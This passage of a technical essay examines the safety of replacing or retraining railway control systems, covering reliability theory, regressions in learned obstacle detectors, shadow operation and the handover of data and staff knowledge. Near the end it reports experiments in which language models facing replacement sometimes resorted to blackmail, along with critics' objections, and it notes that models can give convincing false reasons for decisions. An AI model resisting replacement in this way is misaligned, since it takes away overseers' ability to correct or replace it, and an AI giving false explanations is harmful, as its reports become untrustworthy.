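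After a single failure, the system also gets no credit for the possibility that it has no faults. With some starting beliefs, no number of later successes is then enough. This may be too pessimistic if the repair was good, but assuming instead that each new version is better than the last requires its own value of *c*.

### Do the assumptions hold on a railway?

The replacement theorem suits systems that respond to separate demands, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. A request to an interlocking is fairly similar to such a demand. Train protection, however, works continuously and carries information forward from one moment to the next. Some of its faults might appear only after weeks without a restart, or just after one. Salako and colleagues expected similar results for continuous operation, but Salako and Muhammad warn that the results may differ in ways that matter.

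**The required reliability** is a bigger obstacle. If the crossover with a tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour handles 20 requests an hour, the interlocking is allowed only one dangerous mistake in 2 billion requests. A metro with 100 such crossovers, running 20 hours a day for 25 years, would handle about 365 million requests. Even if the old system handled all of them safely, that record would show with 99% confidence only that it makes fewer than about 1.3 dangerous mistakes in 100 million requests, a limit 25 times the tolerable rate.

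This figure would become *p*, and without some confidence that the new interlocking is faultless, no amount of testing could bring the worst case below *p*. The safety case for the new interlocking therefore still has to rest mainly on how its engineers built and checked it.

Traffic usually changes too. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to a new environment. They cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4, as a warning. Its engineers wrongly believed that the new rocket would be no more demanding for the unit.

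A railway that replaces its signalling to gain capacity changes both the system and the conditions it operates in. It therefore has to show that the new system would be no less safe under the old timetable, and that the new timetable is no harder to run safely. If it is 95% sure of each claim, its confidence that both are true could be as low as 90%. The second claim is also doubtful, because a busier junction gives rare combinations of events more chances to occur.

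Emergencies are too rare for the old record to cover well. The probability of failure on demand is an average over all demands, so a system can improve overall while becoming much worse in one situation. For example, suppose an old system fails on one demand in 100,000 in all circumstances. Its successor fails on one ordinary demand in a million, but on every demand just after a backup computer takes over. If one demand in a million comes just after a takeover, the new system fails on about two demands in a million. Its average failure rate is a fifth of the old system's, even though it always fails just after a takeover.

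An assessor who compared only overall safety would accept this system as globally at least equivalent. Requiring a separate comparison for each kind of emergency would be safer, but the old system may have very little record for each kind. If it went through 40 takeovers without a dangerous failure, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of a dangerous failure in each takeover was below about 7%. When the backup computer is a new feature, as it was on the Tsuen Wan line, the old system has no record to compare.

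### Where would a value for *c* come from?

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on this confidence, and they chose the values in their examples arbitrarily. For a bug fix, they suggest an assessor might cautiously use 0.5, because programmers make software better more often than they make it worse. For other changes, they suggest the assessor might look at how often similar changes have made software worse, or at the reliability of the tools used to compare the two programs.

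Railways could in principle count how many past replacements were at least as safe as the systems they replaced. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 90% of new systems meet that standard would take 29 replacements without an exception. But nobody publishes such a count, and each case would be hard to classify. A new interlocking that has run for ten years without a dangerous failure could still be less safe than an old one that ran for 30 years without one.

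A count would also mix very different changes. A supplier that has installed the same CBTC product on 20 metros can rely on the product's record much more than one that has modified it heavily for a single customer. Relying on the record is harder still for a learned component, because [retraining can make it fail in cases that the old version handled correctly](#).

Even without a reliable value for *c*, an assessor can use the theorem to work out how high *c* would have to be to support a supplier's claim. Suppose a supplier says that its new system, before any testing, should fail at most twice as often as an old one that certainly fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. For this claim to hold in the worst case, the supplier would have to be 99.9% sure that the new system is no worse than the old one. If there is even a 1% doubt about the old system's figure, no value of *c* is high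 enough.

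## What is different about updating or replacing a learned model?

When engineers correct a speed table in a train protection system, they can show which functions use the table and leave the rest of the safety case unchanged. They can't do this when they retrain an obstacle detector. The new version may be better on average but still miss people the old one detected, and engineers can find those cases only by testing. This makes frequent updates hard to approve, but a detector that is never updated may get worse as the line changes.

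### Why a small retraining can change any result

When engineers change conventional software, they carry out a change impact analysis, following the records that link the changed module to requirements, tests and other modules. They can treat the safety argument in the same way. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a method that marks each part of the argument for reuse, rechecking or revision. If a change affects only the station announcements, for example, the engineers can reuse the argument about braking.

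This gives little assurance for a neural network, because every image passes through the same parameters. Zeller points out in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* that learned systems behave in a highly non-linear way and are hard to break down into functional blocks that people understand.

A hypothetical detector with only two parameters shows how retraining can change a rule. It measures a shape's height *h* in metres and its contrast *b* with the background on a scale from 0 to 2, and reports a person if 2*h* + *b* is at least 3. Engineers then add images of people lying down to the training data, and retraining replaces 2*h* + *b* with *h* + 2*b* in the rule.

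| Person on the track | *h* | *b* | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying down in an orange vest | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.6, missed | 4.0, detected |
| Standing in a grey coat | 1.7 | 0.2 | 3.6, detected | 2.1, missed |

The engineers did not change the images of standing people, yet the new version fails to detect one of those people. With other parameter values, the model would detect both people, but training is meant to minimize total errors and may produce a model that misses the person in the grey coat if that avoids more errors elsewhere. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that, in general, ordinary training reduces the average chance of an error without constraining the result for any particular example.

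A network with millions of parameters has more capacity to keep its old abilities while it learns new ones, but nobody can tell from the parameters whether it has kept them. Change impact analysis still works for the software around the network, so it can show that the brakes respond to the detector's reports as before. It cannot predict which people the detector will miss after the update.

### Sixty misses fixed and forty added

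In another hypothetical example, engineers test an old and a new detector on the same 10,000 scenes, each with a person on the track. The old detector misses 100 people and the new one misses 80.

| | New version detects | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version detects | 9,860 | 40 |
| Old version misses | 60 | 40 |

The new version fixes 60 misses and adds 40. The added misses are regressions, which researchers also call negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced the usual measure, the negative flip rate, which is the number of regressions divided by the number of test cases. Here the rate is 0.4%.

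The versions agree on 9,900 scenes, so only the other 100 help to show which is better. If the versions were equally good, each of those 100 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

z = (60 − 40) ÷ √(60 + 40) = 2.0

If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 5% of the time, so the improvement is only marginally significant. An assessor with no other information might be about 98% confident that the new version is no worse. That would supply the missing *c* in the replacement theorem, but only for scenes like those in the test.

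In practice the evidence is often weaker. Test scenes tend to come from film, and neighbouring frames look almost the same. If the 100 disagreements come in groups of five similar frames, there are only 12 independent fixes and 8 independent regressions, and z falls to 0.9. The evidence is also weaker if engineers train several candidates and keep the best, as they may do. If they test 20 candidates that are no better than the old version, the chance that at least one reaches z = 2.0 is about 37%, assuming the results are independent.

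The location of the regressions can matter more than the average. Suppose the 10,000 scenes cover 50 stations, with 200 scenes each, and all 40 regressions are at one station. The new version then misses at least one person in five there, and no more than one in 245 at the other stations. A railway should not release this version for that station, whatever the average. Smaller clusters also deserve attention, because if the 40 regressions fell at random, the chance that at least one station would have six or more is below 1%. Engineers should therefore sort regressions by place, light and type of obstacle before they look at the total.

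### How often real models regress

No published count of regressions in a railway detector is known, but researchers have measured them in image classifiers. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) used ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. They trained an old model on 500 kinds and a larger new model on all 1,000, then compared the two on photographs of the original 500.

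The new model had a lower error rate than the old one, 22.3% against 25.6%. But in 6.1% of all the photographs, it made errors that the old model had not. It must therefore have fixed the old model's errors in about 9.4%, so there were roughly two regressions for every three fixes, as in the invented example.

Ricci and colleagues then changed the training in two ways. A classifier gives each category a score and picks the highest. During training, they added a bonus to the scores of the new categories, so an old category needed a larger lead to be picked. Removing the bonus after training left the old categories with that larger lead. They also used distillation, training their model to imitate the outputs of both the old model and a separately trained new one, with extra weight on the photographs that each had classified correctly.

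| Training method | Regressions | Error rate on the original 500 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.1% | 22.3% |
| Imitating eight new models and the old one | 4.3% | 20.4% |
| Bonus and distillation, version with fewest regressions | 3.5% | 19.8% |
| Bonus and distillation, version with fewest errors | 3.8% | 19.2% |

In a similar experiment with old and new models of the same size, the share of regressions fell from 9.2% to 7.7% with the bonus alone, to 8.1% with one form of distillation alone, and to 6.1% with both. However, the bonus alone made the model worse at the new categories.

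Retraining only part of a network can still cause regressions. When Ricci and colleagues retrained just the last layer of a network on a different set of photographs, the regression rate was 7.1%, which their method reduced to 3.3%.

These percentages should not be applied directly to a train, because doubling the number of categories is a drastic update and a detector that only has to find obstacles would probably regress less. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) examines a case closer to a railway's, in which engineers get more data for the same task. Ordinary retraining on the old and new data together still led to many regressions. The proposed remedy is to set the model's parameters between their old and retrained values.

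None of these methods removes all regressions. Engineers can try to make zero regressions a condition of training, but they can check this only on the examples they have. They also can't easily predict which cases to retest. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single signal reliably identified which answers would regress when a language model was updated. This is weak evidence about obstacle detectors, which are very different from language models, but it supports rerunning every test after each retraining.

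A railway can also keep the old detector running beside the new one. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes research on choosing between the two models' predictions or combining them. If a train brakes whenever either version reports an obstacle, only the 40 people in the example whom both versions miss go undetected, instead of 80. The train also keeps every detection the old version would have made, provided that version still receives the same kind of images. But it stops for both versions' false alarms, so if the railway retrained the detector to get rid of false alarms, keeping the old version would bring them all back.

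### How safe.trAIn would update a detector

Suppliers usually update conventional safety software only every few months or years, because reassessment takes so long. The engineers on safe.trAIn, the German project on driverless regional trains, expected a learned detector to need updates throughout its life. Trains would meet situations missing from the training data, the line would change, and new laws might require new tests. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, set out a repeating process, which runs roughly as follows:

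1. Monitors on the train look for scenes unlike the training data. The train records them and, if necessary, goes into a safe state, for example by stopping.
2. Engineers compare the recordings with the operating conditions for which they designed the train. They select new training images, add rare cases and artificial images, and check the labels.
3. They retrain the model. If they also change its design, they may need a different safety argument.
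4. They test the model alone, then with the conventional software in a simulator, then on the real computers and sensors, and finally on a test track. If the model fails, they go back to the data, the design or the training.
5. They add the results to the safety case, and an independent assessor reviews it.
6. The railway releases the new version after a successful assessment, and the monitors start looking for the next problem.

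Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, write that every change to the model or its data, even a small one, must go through the whole process. Software then automatically updates the affected parts of the safety case. They report that after a change to the model, the project could update all the related safety analyses and test results consistently.

An assessor needs good records to know that the test results belong to the version the train will run. Engel and Ortmeier (2025), in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAln)*, describe a platform built for the project that repeats evaluations under the same conditions and digitally signs the reports. For robots, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends a rule that marks a check as out of date when a component it depends on changes.

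The assessor's review still limits how quickly a retrained model can enter service. If each review takes three months, an assessor working on one version at a time can approve only four a year, even if the engineers can retrain the model in a day. Zeller and colleagues leave open how an assessor could reuse earlier results for a changed system. ADSO, a German car-industry project, claims in its final report, *ADSO Schlussbericht*, to have shortened the time needed to deliver safe software updates. Railways could borrow its tools for producing evidence, but they would still have to show that a retrained detector finds people on a railway track.

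The process has had only a limited trial. The German testing organisations TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Nord were partners in the project. The TÜV assessment found the approach plausible, with reservations because the system was only a prototype. Missing test data delayed the assessment, according to Röhrig (2025) in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, TÜV Rheinland's report on its part in the project.

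Röhrig also notes that EN 50716, the software standard, lists AI as "not recommended" for SIL 1 to SIL 4. A supplier can still use AI, but has to justify the exception and show that its own measures are effective enough for the required SIL. The supplier would presumably have to do this again for each retrained version, which EU rules would normally treat as a significant change anyway.

The process needs a direct comparison between versions, because the measures that Zeller and colleagues name, such as robustness and uncertainty, describe one version at a time. If the limit were 100 misses in 10,000 scenes, the new detector in the earlier example would pass with 80, and its 40 regressions might go unnoticed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that a better average score does not by itself justify releasing an update. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction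 for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a safety case that compares each version with the previous one and covers how to go back to it.

Reinstalling the previous version of the software is usually easy, but it may not restore the old performance. If the railway has replaced the cameras since the last update, the old version will receive images that nobody tested it on.

### Freeze the model or keep updating it?

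A model could in principle keep learning while trains carry passengers. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes this continual learning, in which changes accumulate, from retraining that replaces one fixed version with another. Continual learning is poorly suited to a safety function. If 50 trains each learned from their own journeys, the railway would soon have 50 different detectors, none of them in the form the assessor approved. EPSF avoids this by requiring a frozen model.

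The practical choice is how often to replace one frozen version with another. The main argument for updating is drift. In data drift, the incoming images change, perhaps because the railway installs new platform lighting or trees grow beside the line. In concept drift, the correct answer changes, for example if the railway decides a worker standing one metre from the track now counts as an obstacle.

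Zeller and Schnitzer found methods in the literature for monitoring data drift, but safe.trAIn had not applied them. Such a monitor can detect that the images look different, but it can't directly detect that the detector is missing more people. To measure how many it misses, the railway needs people to check a sample of the recordings.

A rough calculation compares the safety of freezing a detector with that of updating it every year. Suppose a frozen detector misses 1% of people in its first year and 0.2 percentage points more each year after that, reaching 1.8% in the fifth. Yearly updates would keep the miss rate at 1%, except that some updates contain a serious regression that testing does not find. A bad update raises the miss rate to 5% until the next update replaces it.

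Over five years, the frozen detector accumulates 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2 extra percentage points. Yearly updating means four updates, and each bad one adds 4 points, so if a share *p* of them is bad, the expected total is 16*p* points. The two totals are equal when *p* is one in eight. If drift were five times slower, they would be equal at one in 40.

Nobody has published either number for a railway. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one update in eight is bad, a railway would need 23 good updates in a row. That would take 23 years at one update a year, and the railway might not notice a bad one. Updating for a measured reason is therefore better than updating on a fixed schedule. If the detector has a known weakness at one station, a lower speed limit there may deal with it sooner than retraining, without changing the detector's behaviour anywhere else.

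### What a learned model can show in the shadows

Under safe.trAIn's process, a new model first runs in shadow mode during field tests and only later controls the train. In shadow mode, a retrained detector records when it would have braked, without braking the train.

Shadow operation finds regressions efficiently because people need to examine only the scenes where the versions disagree, which in the earlier example means 100 scenes instead of 10,000. This review will not find the 40 people whom both versions missed, because the versions agree on those scenes. A laser scanner or a random check of the recordings could reveal some of these people.

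People on the track are also rare. If a fleet encounters one a week, six months of shadow operation provides 26 cases. If the new version detects all 26, engineers can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than 11% of such cases. They can still use the recordings to test every later version.

A bigger limitation, which also applies to conventional systems, is that shadow operation cannot show what would have happened if the new model had been controlling the train. For example, if the new detector would have braked for a plastic bag 400 metres ahead, the recording cannot show whether it would have recognised the bag in time to release the brakes, or whether the train would have stopped in a tunnel and held up the trains behind it.

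This matters even more for a learned dispatcher, because each decision changes the railway that the next one must deal with. Suppose the new dispatcher makes one decision a minute and agrees with the old one 95% of the time. The chance that they have agreed on all of the first *n* decisions is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below half after 14 minutes and to about 5% after an hour. After the first disagreement, the new dispatcher is responding to train positions and delays that its own decisions might not have produced. It may appear to handle a queue of trains well when it would never have let that queue form, or it may never have to deal with a queue that it would have caused.

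Engineers can simulate what would have happened after each disagreement if the new dispatcher had been in control. The result depends on how well the simulator predicts things like how long passengers take to board a crowded train. A live trial avoids that problem, and the railway can limit the consequences by running it late in the evening with a controller ready to take over. But a quiet evening provides little evidence about the rush hour, when a bad decision can delay the most trains.

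## What must the old system pass on to its successor, and how?

After 20 years of service, much of the knowledge needed to run a metro is missing from the control system's original design documents. Some of it is in data files, some in settings that engineers have adjusted over the years, and some only in the staff's memory. A new system can pass all its tests and still lack part of this knowledge, because the people who write the tests work from those documents.

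There are five kinds of operational knowledge, and a railway loses each in a different way.

| Kind | Example | How a railway loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | Track layout, gradients, lists of conflicting routes | Engineers convert it wrongly or copy it from an outdated drawing |
| Live state | Train positions, temporary speed restrictions | A computer restarts, or takes over without a complete copy |
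| Tuned parameters | The braking rate that works in rain | The new supplier starts from its own default values |
| Undocumented behaviour | A delay that other equipment has come to rely on | Nobody lists it as a requirement, so nobody builds it |
| Staff knowledge | Which farm crossing has slow traffic at milking time | People retire or move to another control centre |

### Moving the fixed data

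Fixed data is the easiest kind to transfer, because a computer can check all of it against rules. For example, the place a signal protects must lie beyond the signal in the direction of travel. *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways* (Lecomte, Burdy and Leuschel, 2012) reports that people usually needed more than six months to check 100,000 items of metro data against 200 rules. A tool developed for the manufacturer Alstom checked up to 50,000 spreadsheet cells against up to 200 rules in about ten minutes, so engineers could repeat the whole check after every correction.

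Badeau and Doche-Petit (2012), in *Formal Data Validation with Event-B*, describe a fuller procedure for a metro's CBTC data:

1. A tool converts the binary files that the safety equipment loads into a readable format.
2. A second tool, developed independently, converts the result back, and engineers check that it matches the original file.
3. Two different programs check the readable data against the rules.

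The third step took a few minutes for several million numbers, and the two programs never contradicted each other.

Each step can still miss an error. If both conversion tools treat centimetres as metres, the file comes back unchanged, which hides the mistake. A rule can also be faulty. In one case, a definition that should have produced a set of track blocks always produced an empty one, so every rule that used it passed, much as the crossover rule did at Tsuen Wan. The remedy was to test complex rules on small examples with deliberate errors.

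The rules also check the data only against other data. If the database places a set of points ten metres from its true position and the rest of the database agrees, the data will pass every rule. Somebody therefore has to measure the track, preferably somebody who did not prepare the data. In Belgium, according to *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015), experts wrote the interlocking data by hand and then tested it themselves, although the engineer in charge also reviewed it. An expert who had misread the track plan could easily repeat the mistake in the tests.

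A railway can lose its means of checking data as well as the data itself. Lecomte and colleagues mention a program of more than 300,000 lines that checked the data for Paris's Line 14. It was too hard to maintain or adapt, so the operator's laboratory started developing a new, general tool for Line 1. The rules for checking data are more likely to outlast a program if people can read them separately from it.

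### Rebuilding the live state

A list of train positions is out of date within seconds, so the new system needs either a fresh copy or its own way to find the trains. Trackside equipment such as axle counters can help. These count the wheels entering and leaving a section of track, and report the section as occupied until the two counts match.

Without trackside train detection, a restart is slow. The ERTMS Users Group's *ERTMS/ETCS Hybrid Train Detection* (2025) explains that a system relying only on reports from trains would have no information about the trains in its area after a restart. Staff would have to "sweep" the whole area by running trains through it cautiously to confirm that the track is clear. One train sweeping 20 km at 20 km/h needs an hour. Ten trains each sweeping 2 km need only six minutes, but there has to be a train in every stretch. The group's design therefore keeps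 a limited amount of trackside detection.

Trackside detection gives an incomplete picture, however. RCA's *Track Occupancy Concept* (2022) notes that an "occupied" section may contain one vehicle, several, or none if the detector is faulty, and that the detector does not identify the vehicles. In EU-Rail's *Traffic CS Technical Design Decisions* (2026), a draft design for future European signalling, the system creates a separate record for each occupied area it cannot link to a known train. It keeps the record until a train reports from that area or it has proof that the track is clear.

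Sweeping does not always provide that proof. A vehicle with no radio connection could follow the sweeping train into the track it has just cleared, a hazard that the ERTMS Users Group calls a "shadow train". *Introduction to Moving Block Specification* (2023) also notes that some areas have to stay "unknown" even after a train has passed. This makes sense for a work site, because the crew may not have finished even if the track is empty.

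The new system cannot recover a temporary speed restriction from trackside equipment, because sensors cannot detect that engineers ordered trains to slow down for a weak bridge. Nor can they detect an order not to move a set of points while somebody repairs them. EU-Rail's draft requires such restrictions to survive both planned downtime and a system crash, which they failed to do on the Cambrian line.

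Stored restrictions also have to match the new track data. If a speed restriction applies to a bridge in "section 47" and the new system numbers its sections differently, trains may slow down in the wrong place. The handover should include the number of restrictions in force, so that the new system can distinguish an empty list from one that failed to load.

### What must hold at the moment of transfer

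*A formal approach for correct-by-construction system substitution* (Babin, 2014) distinguishes a cold start, in which the new system begins from its own initial state, from a warm or hot start, in which it recovers the old system's state and continues from there. Replacing the software over a weekend, while the trains are parked, is close to a cold start, although the new system still needs the speed restrictions from the old one. A backup computer that takes over during rush hour makes a hot start.

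For a hot start, Babin uses a "horizontal invariant", a statement linking the data of the two systems that must be true when control passes. His example is an online shop, where two baskets on different websites replace one that has failed:

old basket = new basket 1 ∪ new basket 2

The symbol ∪ means everything in either basket. A further condition prevents any item from being in both. Babin proved these properties in Event-B, a relative of the B method. The model that preserves the customer's basket needed 230 proofs, of which the software completed 214 automatically.

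A railway needs a slightly different condition. Let O be the set of track sections that a system treats as occupied or reserved for a train, and R the set of restrictions it enforces. The new system may be more cautious than the old one, but not less:

O(old) ⊆ O(new) and R(old) ⊆ R(new)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. An extra entry on the right delays a train, while a missing one could cause a collision.

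The shop's ban on duplicates would be dangerous here. If two new computers replace one, a train standing across the boundary between their areas has to appear in both sets. Otherwise, one computer could send another train into it.

These conditions concern only the two systems' records, so a perfect copy also includes any errors in the old system's records. The new system should therefore compare its records with the trackside detection and treat a section as occupied if either shows it as occupied.

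The conditions also have to hold at a single moment. A train at 80 km/h covers 111 metres in five seconds. If copying the data takes that long, the old system must either stop changing the data during the copy or send every change as well. Reserved track must cover every permission that trains already hold, because a train can act on a permission issued just before the switch. Only one system may issue new permissions at any time. Trains may have to wait if neither system issues them for a few seconds, but two systems issuing them at once could give two trains the same crossover.

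Engineers can prove that a transfer meets these conditions, but only for the data they have listed. At Tsuen Wan the list was incomplete, and a proof based on it could have omitted the same data.

### Settings and behaviour that nobody wrote down

ORR's *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025) explains that incorrect braking data can reduce a railway's capacity or make it unsafe. Train protection that underestimates a train's brakes makes the train slow down too early, while train protection that overestimates them cannot supervise the train safely. For example, a train at 80 km/h that slows by 1 metre per second squared stops 247 metres after the brakes take hold. If it slows by only 0.7 metres per second squared, perhaps because the rails are wet, it needs 353 metres. A system set up with the dry-rail value would underestimate that stopping distance by 106 metres.

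ORR notes that automatic driving typically brakes harder and later, and that the industry still has to find ways for it to allow for slippery rails. Years of adjustment on one line are therefore valuable, but the resulting settings may not work in another system. For example, engineers may have chosen a setting of 0.7 partly because the old computer responded slowly. The railway should hand over the measurements behind the setting, such as stopping distances by place, weather and type of train, so that the new supplier can work out its own value.

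Undocumented behaviour is harder to hand over because nobody knows to look for it. Suppose an old interlocking takes 12 seconds to open a route out of a station. Engineers later add a crossing for track workers, with warning lights that come on when a controller requests the route. A replacement interlocking opens the route in two seconds, so workers get ten seconds less warning. Both systems meet their specifications, which don't mention the 12-second delay.

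A specification can also depend on assumptions that only its authors would recognise. *Modeling and verification method for an early validation of a train system* (2019) describes a rule that a train could not stand still on a neutral section, where the line supplies no electricity. The engineers who wrote it were thinking of main-line trains, but a train parked in a depot is technically on a neutral section too, so under the rule nobody could start it. Developers who knew railways might have interpreted the rule sensibly, but a new supplier could implement it literally.

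Engineers can look for such differences by replaying recorded days through the new system. They feed it the inputs that the old system received and investigate where the outputs differ. They can choose a day with a flood or a broken-down train, and repeat it after every software change. A replay would quickly show that the new interlocking opens the route ten seconds sooner, but someone would still have to work out what else depends on the delay.

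Like shadow operation, replay becomes less informative once the new system makes a different decision from the old one. The recordings also have gaps. A telephone call may explain why a controller held a train, but the log shows only that the train waited. If the log records times to the nearest second, engineers may be unable to tell the order of two messages that arrived a tenth of a second apart.

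Engineers can also try to recover the old system's rules from its code or its logs. The code gives the exact rule but often not the reason. An instruction to delay a route by 12 seconds might protect somebody, compensate for a relay the railway scrapped years ago, or be a mistake. Logs are less precise. If they show that the old system always held connecting trains for passengers arriving up to two minutes late, and never for those more than five minutes late, the limit could be anywhere in between. Running the old program with delays of three and four minutes would narrow the range.

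Keeping every unexplained rule would preserve the old system's faults and perhaps its limit on capacity. If an unexplained rule makes trains wait, a reasonable compromise is to keep it until someone has found out what it does. If it lets trains move, the compromise is to leave it out until someone has justified it. Waiting can still cause problems, for example in a crowded tunnel, but they are usually easier to notice than a missing protection.

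### What the signallers know

RAIB's *Class investigation into factors affecting safety-critical human performance in signalling operations* (2020) found that experienced British signallers knew about local peculiarities that inexperienced ones did not, and that inexperience was linked to some kinds of incident. Network Rail's research suggested that signallers get only about half of this knowledge from documents and pick up the rest informally.

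Network Rail has been moving control of much of the main line into 12 large centres. ORR is concerned that signallers may lose their geographical knowledge in the move, especially of level crossings. *Command, controlling and signalling*, a more recent version of ORR's chapter, repeats the warning. For example, a signaller in a local box may know that one farmer needs five minutes to get his cattle across, while someone controlling a much larger area from a distant centre may see only the name of the crossing.

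A signaller working locally can also mistake one crossing for another. In June 2015, the signaller in a small lever-operated box at Marshbrook in Shropshire let a tractor cross, believing the driver was calling from a different crossing about six miles away. A train passed just after the tractor had cleared the track. The industry's investigators noted that the buttons showing where a call came from had a potentially confusing layout. A display that clearly identifies the caller's crossing would be safer than relying on the signaller's memory, so a railway should build some of this knowledge into the new equipment instead of teaching it to the next signaller.

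Engineers can collect the rest by interviewing experienced staff. Questions about particular incidents are likely to work better than general ones. Watching staff work in a simulator also helps, because people often cannot describe what they do out of habit. RAIB notes that simulation can also help new staff gain experience faster. But interviews also turn up bad habits. Signallers had developed some of their strategies to work around the equipment or procedures more efficiently, so engineers need to check each strategy before they copy it.

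The railway also has to act on the answers. Staff at York's control centre commented early on the screen layouts, but the final design did not reflect their views. Before the Hockham Road collision, Network Rail had installed fewer screens at the new workstation than the signallers had requested or an ergonomics assessment had recommended. After the accident, it installed more than the signallers had asked for.

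RAIB recommended that Network Rail study what experienced signallers know and use the findings in training, which it first planned to do by September 2021. Stewart (2025), writing for ORR, reports that the company commissioned two research projects and included the findings in its procedure for selecting and training signallers. ORR closed the recommendation in June 2025. The new procedure was still out for consultation that February, so it was too early to tell whether signallers trained under it would know more.

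### Handing over a learned system

If the old system uses machine learning, the railway can pass on the training data, the model's weights (the parameter values learned in training), or the model's outputs for the successor to imitate.

| Method | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | People can inspect and correct it, and any new model can learn from it | The successor may behave differently even in familiar cases |
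| Weights | They preserve the old behaviour almost exactly | They need the same network design and similar sensors, and people cannot review them by reading them |
| Imitation | It works between different designs and needs few new labels | It copies mistakes and covers only the examples used |

Passing on the old model's weights is closer to keeping that model than to replacing it. Retraining the model for new cameras makes regressions possible again.

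Imitation can reduce regressions, as the experiments with image classifiers showed, but it also preserves errors. Take the detector that misses 100 people in 10,000 scenes. A successor that imitates it perfectly misses the same 100. Now suppose the successor gives the same answer as the old detector in 99.5% of scenes, and that the differences are spread evenly. It misses

100 × 0.995 + 9,900 × 0.005 = 149 people

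The successor repeats nearly all of the old system's mistakes and adds about 50 new ones. Although its agreement score is 99.5%, it is 50% more likely than the old system to miss someone.

Rare events are a bigger problem for a dispatcher that learns to imitate its predecessor from logs. Suppose there are 30 kinds of serious disruption, each of which happens once in 20 years on average. Two years of logs will contain about three of them. The new dispatcher will still issue commands in the other 27, with no examples to learn from. Even the three recorded cases may be of little use if a human controller took over and gave orders by telephone. The dispatcher may also learn habits that no longer serve a purpose, such as avoiding a platform that was closed for repairs when the logs were recorded.

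The railway should therefore hand over mainly its training data, with corrected labels and a list of situations the data does not cover. The old model's outputs are still useful for comparison with the new model's, because people can label the scenes where the two disagree. Engineers can also fill gaps in the logs by running the old dispatcher through simulated emergencies, but railway staff still have to decide whether its responses were right.

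### Could an outgoing AI agent brief or judge its successor?

Suppose a railway let an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software, manage its daily operations, and then wanted to replace it. The agent could save the engineers setting up its successor a lot of time by searching years of logs, drafting a list of unusual cases and answering their questions. But a language model can give a convincing reason for a decision that was not the real cause, and it has no reliable information about events missing from its records. Its briefing should therefore cite log entries that people can look up.

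It is unclear whether any railway has such an agent. The large dispatching model being piloted in China may be the closest, but the published description does not show how much authority it has. ORR describes British traffic management systems that predict conflicts between trains and offer plans to resolve them, which conventional software can also do. Neither description mentions an AI system briefing or assessing its replacement.

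Using the agent to judge its successor is harder to defend. If it treats its own decisions as the standard, it will count improvements as errors. If both models learned from similar data, they may make the same mistakes, so the agent's approval would be weak evidence.

The agent may also be biased against being replaced. In experiments since 2025, some language models that were told they would be replaced sometimes took harmful steps to prevent it, including blackmail. Critics object that the researchers invented the scenarios and left the models few other options, and that the models may have recognised a test or continued a fictional story. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave on a railway. A railway can avoid relying on the agent to be impartial by making a protected copy of the logs before the handover begins and having people decide whether the successor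 is good enough.

### Checkable records and a working old version

A useful handover record gives each item's value, source, date and reason, and names the person who checked it. An assessor can then trace a wrong speed limit to an old survey and correct the limit. An assessor who has only a summary from the old system's supplier, or from an AI agent, has to take it on trust. A good way to test the records is to have engineers who never worked on the old system set up a simulator from them. Anything the engineers have to ask about is missing from the records.

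Even good records cannot cover questions nobody thought of before the old system left service. The railway should therefore keep the old version in working order even after it stops serving as a fallback for the changeover. If trains start braking unexpectedly near a bridge three years later, engineers can run the old version on the same inputs and see whether it would have braked too. Keeping it costs much less than maintaining a second control system, because it can run in a simulator with no connection to the track.

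To keep the old system running, the railway needs its program, track data, settings and operating system, and either the original computer or an emulator. If the system uses a learned model, the railway also needs the software that prepares the model's images, because a small change in how that software resizes them can change what the model detects. Once a year, engineers should replay a recorded day and compare the results with saved ones, so that they find anything that has stopped working while there are still people who can repair it.
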